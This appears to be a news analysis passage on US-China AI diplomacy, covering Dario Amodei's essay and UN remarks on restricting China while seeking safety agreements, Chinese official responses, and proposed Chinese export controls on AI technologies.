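Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports both parts of the American position, withholding capabilities from China and cooperating with it on safety. In an essay published on 12 September, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and that the United States should slow China down, partly by keeping its chip controls. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. Later that month he told the Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using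 AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check each other's promises and a global system of alerts. He was asking China for commitments, which is more than the United States asked of the Soviet Union when it described the locks on its nuclear weapons.

In reply to the essay, the Chinese foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve no one. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China. The newspaper is often harsher than Chinese diplomats, and less than two weeks later Xi agreed to the dialogue. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, had said in September that the two countries should build up their talks on AI because they increasingly needed to cooperate.

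China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say they want to prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, and that normal international exchanges can continue. If the final list covers any safety methods from Chinese laboratories, American developers may need Beijing's permission to learn them.
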